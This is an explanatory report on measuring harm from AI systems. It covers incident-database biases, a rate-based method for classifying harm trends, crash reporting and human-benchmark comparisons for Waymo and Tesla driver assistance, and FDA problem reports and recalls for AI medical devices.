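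In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy found malicious intent in eight of 92 incidents (9%). Since then, cheap tools for cloning voices and making fake nudes from photographs have given criminals many more ways to use AI. But the rise from 9% to 43% doesn't measure the growth of crime, because the newer figure comes from a different mix of databases and covers a wider category.

The database's coding rules make it impossible to work out what share of the harm came from machines acting on their own. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The rules give this accident the same type as a failed image classifier or an office program that deletes the wrong files. They would class a deliberate attack by an autonomous weapon as misuse, alongside hacking.

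Nor is there a label for narrow and general-purpose systems. The latest entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database in September 2026 show the problem:

- two American police officers who used licence-plate readers to follow women
- a Florida man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour with "nudify" software
- a medical note-taking program that wrote false drug use into an Australian patient's record
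- a knife attack on three children in Zurich, which the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT

The plate readers and the nudify software are narrow, and ChatGPT is general-purpose. The note-taking program does one job, but it is unclear from the entry whether its maker built it on a general-purpose model.

Sorting the entries by hand would help only partly. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues found no named organisation that had supplied or used the system, and the only detail available may be that a scammer "used AI". General-purpose systems clearly account for many of the rest. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, which owns both Google's chatbot and the robotaxi company Waymo.

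### What the news leaves out

A harm must pass six filters to enter a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person willing to report it, the report must reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition.

Small disadvantages multiply at each step. Suppose a dramatic incident has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a dull one has a 60% chance:

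- dramatic: 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%
- dull: 0.6⁶ ≈ 5%

These percentages are invented, but they show how a 1.5-fold advantage at each filter becomes an elevenfold advantage overall. A fatal robotaxi crash in California has every advantage: a death, a police report, a famous company and many English-speaking journalists. Mengesha and colleagues give an opposite example, a credit-scoring program in a non-English-speaking country that marks down everyone in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, nobody can afford to sue, and the bank eventually replaces the program without anyone having identified the pattern.

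The databases rely mostly on English-language coverage, but they include some cases reported in other languages. The Zurich entry rests on a Swiss article in German, and some volunteers use machine translation to look for cases abroad. Large companies also get disproportionate attention. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with company filings, five companies accounted for 76%. These companies also have enormous numbers of users, so the figure reflects how many people use their products as well as how well known they are.

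Press attention can make a less common type of crime seem more important than a more common one. The fraud against Arup is the most widely reported scam that used a fake voice or face, but *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) finds that voice-clone scams against families, such as fake kidnappings, make up a larger share of reported incidents than frauds like Arup's.

A single entry can also cover almost any amount of harm. In August 2024, South Koreans discovered that people were making and sharing sexual deepfakes of pupils and others at more than 500 schools. There were thousands of victims, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. *The Deepfakes We Missed* refers to this as one incident. A count of entries would give it the same weight as one false note in a patient's file.

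Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum count for most kinds of harm. This seems right for the number of events over a long period, but less safe for comparisons between years or between kinds of harm, because the filters don't affect them equally.

### From a count to a rate

Safety researchers, regulators and company risk managers told Mengesha and colleagues that they struggle to find out which harms are increasing. Some compliance teams in finance rely on news links that colleagues share informally. Mengesha's team proposes a method borrowed from public health, where doctors have long had to track diseases that many patients never report.

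It starts with a precise question in four parts, whose initials spell SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** which of them are actually exposed to the danger
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it over

For the delivery robots in the hypothetical city, the question might be how many of the pedestrians who share a pavement with a robot are injured each year. Asking how many children are injured, or how many pedestrians go to hospital, would require different data and might give a different answer.

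The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available for each:

| Tier | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports | High |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Medium |
| 3 | Estimates from experts | Low |
| 4 | Nothing good enough, so the analyst gives no estimate | None |

At the second tier, incident databases provide a minimum for harm, and a broader category provides a maximum. For example, total impersonation fraud is a maximum for voice-cloning fraud, since every fraud with a cloned voice is also an impersonation fraud. If the minimum and maximum both rise, the analyst concludes that harm has risen. If they move in opposite directions, experts have to judge. The analyst reaches no conclusion if the experts cannot agree, or if the top of the plausible range is more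 than 100 times the bottom.

A language model searches the databases for entries that fit the question. The analyst makes no claim from the entries if either period has fewer than three full matches. In a test on two questions, the model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, although each question had only three or four raters.

Comparing two periods cancels out under-reporting only as long as the share of cases that reaches the news stays roughly the same.

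The last step compares the two trends. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per exposure is rising. Mengesha and colleagues then place the result in one of four trajectories, or call it unclassifiable if either trend is too uncertain:

| Harm per exposure | Exposure | Trajectory | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up or flat | Escalating | Urgent attention |
| Down or flat | Up | Mitigating | Close monitoring |
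| Up or flat | Down | Concentrating | Protection for those still exposed |
| Down | Down or flat | Receding | Continue what is being done |

Their figures for driverless cars in the United States show the arithmetic. Recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles:

- change in harm: 1,021 ÷ 537 ≈ 1.9
- change in exposure: 187 ÷ 57 ≈ 3.3
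- change in harm per exposure: 1.9 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 0.58

Harm per exposure fell to about 58% of its earlier level while exposure grew, so the trajectory counts as "mitigating". That label is easy to misread, because the number of crashes still nearly doubled.

### Voice-clone fraud

An earlier version of the paper also applied the method to fraud with cloned voices. The question was how many of the American adults who receive calls or voice messages from unknown parties lose money each year to a scammer using an AI copy of a trusted person's voice.

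For the minimum, the language model found 11 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2022–2023 and 101 for 2024–2025. It estimated that those entries described harm to between 334 and 47,136 people in the first period and between 20,918 and about 4 million in the second. For the maximum, Mengesha and colleagues used losses to impostors of every kind, as reported to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). These losses rose from $2.7 billion in 2023 to $2.95 billion in 2024.

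Exposure was the number of adults whom a scammer could reach by phone, about 257 million, with a plausible range of 244 to 259 million. Since more than 99% of American adults have had a phone for over a decade, the team treated this number as flat. The possible changes are therefore:

- by database entries: (101 ÷ 11) ÷ 1 ≈ 9.2
- by impostor losses: (2.95 ÷ 2.7) ÷ 1 ≈ 1.09

Both numbers are above 1, so harm per exposure had risen and the team classified the fraud as escalating, with medium confidence. But the increase could be anything from 9% to more than ninefold, and the larger figure may partly reflect heavier news coverage, since journalists had far more reason to write about voice cloning in 2024 than in 2022. The victim estimates are also very uncertain. The upper figure of 4 million over two years is hard to reconcile with the 845,806 reports of all impostor scams that the FTC received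 in 2024, unless a very large share of victims never reported.

The exposure figure is the weakest part of the worked case. Having a phone makes a person reachable, but the danger depends on how often they receive cloned-voice calls. If such calls increased tenfold while successful frauds increased 9.2-fold, harm per call would have fallen by 8%, and the same evidence would point to "mitigating". The latest version of the paper omits the worked case.

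### Cases that came out unclassifiable

Changing the denominator also changed the result for deepfake investment scams, in which a fake celebrity might recommend a worthless cryptocurrency. The earlier version again counted the people within reach, about 249 million adults. That number was flat while harm rose, so the trajectory was "escalating". The latest version defines exposure as the number of fraudulent offers people receive, whether or not they fall for them, and nobody has that number.

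Harm probably rose. Matching database entries increased from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose by about half. But the 21 entries could represent from 23 to 970,166 victims, and the FBI's category includes frauds without deepfakes. Security companies report steep growth in detected deepfakes, but their customers don't represent the American public. Mengesha and colleagues therefore declined to classify the trend. They suspect that offers are growing faster than losses, which would mean that harm per exposure is falling (a "mitigating" trajectory), the opposite of their earlier result.

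It was unclear whether harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies was rising or falling. The AI Incident Database had one full match for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year, too few to support any claim. Reports by Verizon, a telecoms company that collects data on security breaches, showed breaches across the financial sector rising from 927 to 1,300, but falling from 117 to 50 among organisations known to have at least 1,000 employees. The fall may reflect a change in who sent data to Verizon, and the victim's size was unknown in most cases.

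Those reports do not separate breaches by how much AI the attackers used. There is also no total for attacks, because a bank may not notice a failed attack and has little reason to publicise it. The AI tools in the paper's account of these attacks include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so a better count would still be of little use for studying narrow systems.

Wrongful arrests after false face matches do involve a narrow system, but the same difficulty arose. The language model found six matching entries in each period, but estimated that the second six described between 15 and 71 harmed people, compared with six before. The best available count of searches covered about 60,000 by seven federal agencies over several years. State and local police, who carry out most such searches, publish no complete total. The team could estimate only the share of local areas using the software, which they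 put at about 27% in 2024 and 32% in 2025 by extrapolating from data that ended in 2020. The trajectory was classified as "escalating" in an earlier version and is listed as unclassifiable in the latest.

The latest version calculates probabilities so that uncertain cases aren't forced into a single category. The analyst gives each estimate a margin of error, and a computer draws thousands of sets of possible values and classifies each set. It then lowers the probabilities of the four trajectories if the direction of either trend is doubtful. If exposure rises in 95% of draws and falls in 5%, its directional confidence is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If harm per exposure falls in 80% and rises in 20%, its directional confidence is 0.60. Multiplying the two gives 0.54, so the four trajectories share 54% and "unclassifiable" gets the other 46%.

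The margins of error are the analyst's rough guesses, and the calculation can't reveal a badly chosen measure of exposure. It works best where somebody has counted both harm and exposure. For driverless cars, whose operators must report many crashes and often publish the miles driven, it gives a 91% probability of "mitigating" and about 2% of "escalating" from 2024 to 2025.

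## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since 2021 the US federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and the public can see these reports. One operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive, so anyone can calculate and debate its fleet's crash rate.

### What companies must report

The rule, Standing General Order 2021-01, covers automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task without human supervision, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a human to supervise. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) reports that the order names 106 companies, including carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. Private owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

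A crash falls under the order if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that margin, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed back control a second before impact. The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
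| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Lesser damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

These terms date from an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, report every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor, and file a monthly report even when they had no crashes to report. NHTSA explained that the one-day deadline kept company staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. The change makes trends harder to interpret, because a fall in reports after June 2025 may only mean that companies no longer report the most minor crashes. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged and applied for a three-year extension.

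NHTSA publishes the reports in monthly files. According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask it to withhold three items that an outside investigator would want: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

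### Why the counts cannot rank companies

In the first ten months of the order, companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving systems. To estimate the paperwork involved, NHTSA now forecasts about 3,704 first reports a year for driver assistance, which it considers a high estimate, and 5,425 for automated driving systems. Operators of automated driving systems must report many minor collisions that makers of driver assistance don't have to report, so the higher figure doesn't mean that automated driving systems are more dangerous.

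Tesla accounted for 273 of those first 392 driver-assistance crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this share more to Tesla's very large fleet than to risk per mile. Tesla's cars also send data back to the company. A maker whose cars don't may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the software was on. A company that monitors its cars closely will therefore report more crashes than an equally safe company that doesn't.

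The order does not require anyone to report miles driven. Similarly, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) found no common standard for comparing the companies' own safety claims.

Even with the miles, a raw count can give the wrong answer. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, worked through the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They began with 1,692 records, which turned out to describe only 977 incidents. After removing those on private property, those with a human driving and those that weren't really crashes, they had 736. Waymo's cars had 372 of these with no driver on board, over about 50 million miles:

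372 ÷ 50 = 7.4 per million miles

Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo would seem to crash nearly twice as often. But most people don't call the police over a scratched bumper, and Waymo had to report it. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 64 of the 372 passed, including the doubtful ones:

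64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 per million miles

That is 68% below the human rate. The judgement reverses the result. It is subjective, although two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's researchers had published comparisons with human drivers earlier, in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found, over 7.1 million driverless miles, 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. In 2025 they extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash.

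The benchmark for human drivers comes from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers collide, both cars count toward the human total, just as a Waymo counts toward Waymo's total whoever caused the crash. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the first number as the benchmark would make a robotaxi look about 70% worse than it is compared with human drivers.

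Waymo applies the same method to its newest figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The results so far are:

| Comparison | Miles | Crashes | Waymo lower by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Serious injury or death | 85% | 39–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
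| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | about 79–85% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | about 85–99% |

The last two intervals are calculated from the number of crashes, assuming the human rate is exact. Waymo's percentages imply 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. The interval based on three crashes is wide, but even its lower end is a large difference.

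The advantage varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Waymo's cars were still hit from behind 40% less often per mile than cars with human drivers, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more, so they don't seem to attract such crashes by braking unexpectedly. The imbalance seems to arise because Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead.

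### The dispute over the benchmark

Waymo employees wrote most of these studies, and the company gains from a good result. The IIHS study best addresses this conflict of interest because its researchers chose their own method and did not work for Waymo, though it still relies on Waymo's figure for miles driven. Insurance claims provide another check, since people with damaged cars have good reason to file them. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the differences were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap. Waymo also took part in this study.

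The human crash rate is harder to measure because people fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes, based on a national estimate from NHTSA, that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and it raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

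Where people drive matters more. Waymo gives the most weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its own cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. In San Francisco the two choices lead to very different benchmarks:

| San Francisco, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figures | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
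| Human drivers | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Waymo | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Difference | 90% lower | 76% lower |

The human figures differ more than fivefold. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for less than a third of that difference, and most of the rest probably comes from the weighting. Waymo's weighting is reasonable for a taxi that spends its day downtown, but the exact percentage depends partly on the method. On the broader measure of crashes worth reporting to the police, Teoh and colleagues found Waymo only 35% better than human drivers in San Francisco and 3% worse in Austin, where it had driven too little for the difference to mean much.

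Both methods leave out freeways. The human benchmark leaves them out as well, which makes the comparison fairer for the roads it covers but provides no evidence about other roads. Neither method tests Waymo in heavy snow, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts also object that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

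Many of the cars also have no one inside who could be hurt, as in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half the miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment, which don't depend on anyone being inside, are also down by 82%. A harsher test would divide all of Waymo's injury crashes by only the miles with a passenger. If half its miles were empty, its rate would double to 1.34, still 64% below the human benchmark. Empty miles weaken the argument more if robotaxis add traffic, because when more miles are driven, a city's total injuries can fall by less than the injury rate does.

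The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing the average driver with a Waymo would probably reduce crashes, which is what a city needs to know. It doesn't show that the software drives as well as a sober person paying attention. Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its record includes miles driven by versions no longer in use.

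These findings cannot be extended to other companies, because Waymo is the only large operator that regularly publishes driverless miles in enough detail for the comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell how often the others crash.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to accumulate useful evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles a fleet would need. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, the chance that it will drive n miles without a death is:

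P(no deaths) = e^(−0.0000000109 × n)

The fleet has shown with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers once this chance falls to 5%, since a fleet as dangerous as people would by then have been very lucky:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A death along the way doesn't end the test, but it raises the distance:

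| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and ended June at 271.3 million, so at that pace it passed 275 million within days. But two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and a second car then struck and killed him. According to the table, two deaths raise the required distance to 578 million miles, about twice what Waymo had driven.

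This comparison is too strict, however, because the rate of 1.09 counts each death once, while the Waymo count includes every fatal crash that involves a Waymo. An equivalent count for human drivers would include every car in a fatal pile-up. In the IIHS data, which allow a better comparison, human drivers on comparable roads were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's distance.

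Waymo does not list deaths separately, but its figures imply only three crashes with serious injury or death. Unless a case is still waiting for a police report, two or three of them were fatal. If human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes over the same distance, the chance of two or fewer is about 6%, and of three or fewer about 15%. The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

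Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, that would take some 44 years. Serious injuries and airbag deployments are a practical substitute because they are more common. A car that avoids them will probably avoid most deaths too, though researchers could miss a rare fault that kills without first causing milder crashes.

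### Driver assistance and the attention of drivers

No comparable rate exists for driver assistance, because the federal data contain no mileage and the cars belong to private owners. Most of what is known about its dangers comes from NHTSA's investigations of Tesla. Autopilot, Tesla's older system, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns and traffic lights, but despite its name, it is still driver assistance in customers' cars because the driver must supervise it.

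NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had run into emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. Tesla's software checked that drivers were paying attention mainly by sensing their hands on the steering wheel. In 11 early crashes with suitable data, the software registered most drivers as attentive. Nine received no warning until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine received none at all.

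When the agency closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because the data were poor, another driver was at fault or Autopilot wasn't in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of them. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's checks on whether drivers were paying attention were too weak, given how little Autopilot let drivers do.

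Like the Uber safety driver in Tempe, these drivers were supervising a system in which they rarely had to intervene. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking away from the road.

In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them software with more frequent and prominent warnings. NHTSA then learned of at least 20 crashes in cars with the new software and opened another investigation to determine whether the remedy worked. Drivers had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch that part off.

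NHTSA has also investigated how FSD itself drives. In October 2024 it opened a case on four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, for instance by running red lights or entering the wrong lane. In the second case, NHTSA wanted to know whether drivers had enough warning to step in. Even an attentive driver may react too late if the car suddenly turns into oncoming traffic.

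In September 2026 NHTSA also began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to ordinary cars. The investigation covers five crashes, all into stopped vehicles, that killed three people and injured another 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

Investigators probably see only part of the harm. Tesla's data mainly cover crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or tighten a seat belt, and NHTSA noted in the Autopilot case that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The 956 crashes are therefore a minimum, and a crash rate can't be calculated because the number of miles driven is unknown.

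### Faults that a whole fleet shares

On 11 December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. A few minutes later another Waymo hit the same truck. Both cars misjudged where the truck was going because they ran the same software.

Shared software also makes the repair quick. Waymo updated its cars and, in February 2024, recalled 444 of them. In a recall of this kind, the company notifies NHTSA of the defect and sends new software to every vehicle, usually without a garage visit and often before the public hears of it.

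Crash reports have led to recalls, as the order intended. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo, based partly on reports under the order, after the company's cars had hit gates, chains and other objects that a competent driver would have seen. Each collision was minor and injured no one, so a police force that received a single report would have had no reason to look further. Together, the 16 collisions between 2022 and late 2024 showed a pattern, and Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025.

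The order is much less useful for dangerous mistakes that don't end in a crash. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus that was letting children off, and the school district in Austin counted 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. No child was hurt. The evidence came from a bystander's video and the buses' cameras, since Waymo had no crash to report. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It had updated the software by then, but the Austin district said at least five of the 19 cases came after updates meant to fix the problem.

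A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different shared weakness in Waymo's cars. They were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. This procedure worked for a single broken light, but with lights out across much of the city, so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed and cars blocked junctions. Waymo said its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. Crash rates from ordinary days could not have predicted this failure. Waymo paused the service and later gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would request confirmation less often.

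A third case in 2026 involved freeways. Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to passengers in California only the previous November. In May, it suspended freeway rides nationwide after its cars had entered construction zones. It made changes and began restoring the rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into the same closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November, according to Sataua. Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

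Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with California's ban because the rate covers 271 million miles on surface streets, while the ban applies to freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a comparison. A car can also drive past cones at speed several times before it encounters a road worker. The regulator acted on near misses, which is sensible when every car in the fleet is likely to repeat the mistake, but it had to learn of them from a source other than the federal crash reports.

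In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A week later, Claims Journal reported that the federal government was drafting safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

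## Problem reports and outside tests of medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of faulty medical devices for decades, but it has no measure of use, comparable to Waymo's mileage, from which to calculate a rate of problems. By December 2026 it had authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). Most help radiologists read images, while others monitor heart rhythms, identify bacteria or guide a surgeon's instruments. Researchers can assess how such software performs in use by studying problem reports and recalls, or by testing it on the records of patients it has already scored.

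### How the FDA learns of a fault

A maker must tell the FDA when one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The maker usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act quickly to protect the public. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors, nurses and patients can report if they wish. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. The maker can recall a device to correct a fault, and the FDA lists recalls separately.

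The FDA relies heavily on problem reports because it asks for little evidence before a device goes on sale. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most makers don't have to test the product on patients first.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 problem reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. As with the carmakers' crash reports, these counts can't show which products are most dangerous.

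None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. The categories could also be misleading. Makers filed two reports as deaths, both of users of the glucose meter, but nothing in the accounts indicated that the meter was involved. Another patient received a falsely reassuring result from software that assesses blood flow to the heart. The maker reported an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake.

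### Why an AI error rarely looks like a fault

The reporting system developed around hardware such as hip implants and stents. A surgeon can see that a cracked implant has failed, but if scan-reading software overlooks a tumour and the radiologist accepts the result, the hospital may discover the missed cancer a year later. The hospital also missed some cancers before it bought the software, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect a malfunction.

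A doctor's report about one patient sometimes can't reveal a program's error, even in principle. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the program gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it.

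Doctors may also start ignoring a program they find useless. They are unlikely to report it, because being useless is not a malfunction, and the hospital may keep paying for it.

### What recalls add

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall list. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Makers started 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices.

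That last figure measures how early the recalls came, not the share of devices recalled. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that makers had recalled 5.8% of AI devices cleared by July 2023, which is lower than the rate for other 510(k) devices. The early timing may also be partly because most AI devices are new. If the FDA cleared a device two years ago, its maker cannot yet have recalled it in its fifth year.

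Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their past data. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Publicly traded companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

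A later study supports the link with missing evidence, but less firmly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. Devices in the "unclear" group had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall at any given time than devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high.

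Ren and colleagues found that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no earlier entry in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some entries. Even so, the makers of many of these devices must have learned of the problem another way, such as from their own testing or a customer's complaint. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problem was that people had not used the device as its maker expected.

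### The surgical navigation reports

The TruDi system shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), Reuters counted eight problem reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after. The later reports describe at least ten injuries. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

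Reports per year therefore rose about ninefold, but without a count of operations no one can tell whether the risk per operation rose too. The reports also don't distinguish problems caused by the new algorithm from those caused by the rest of the system. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that a surgeon was using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The lawsuits may settle whether the AI caused injuries, because courts can demand internal records that aren't in the FDA's database and that journalists can't obtain.

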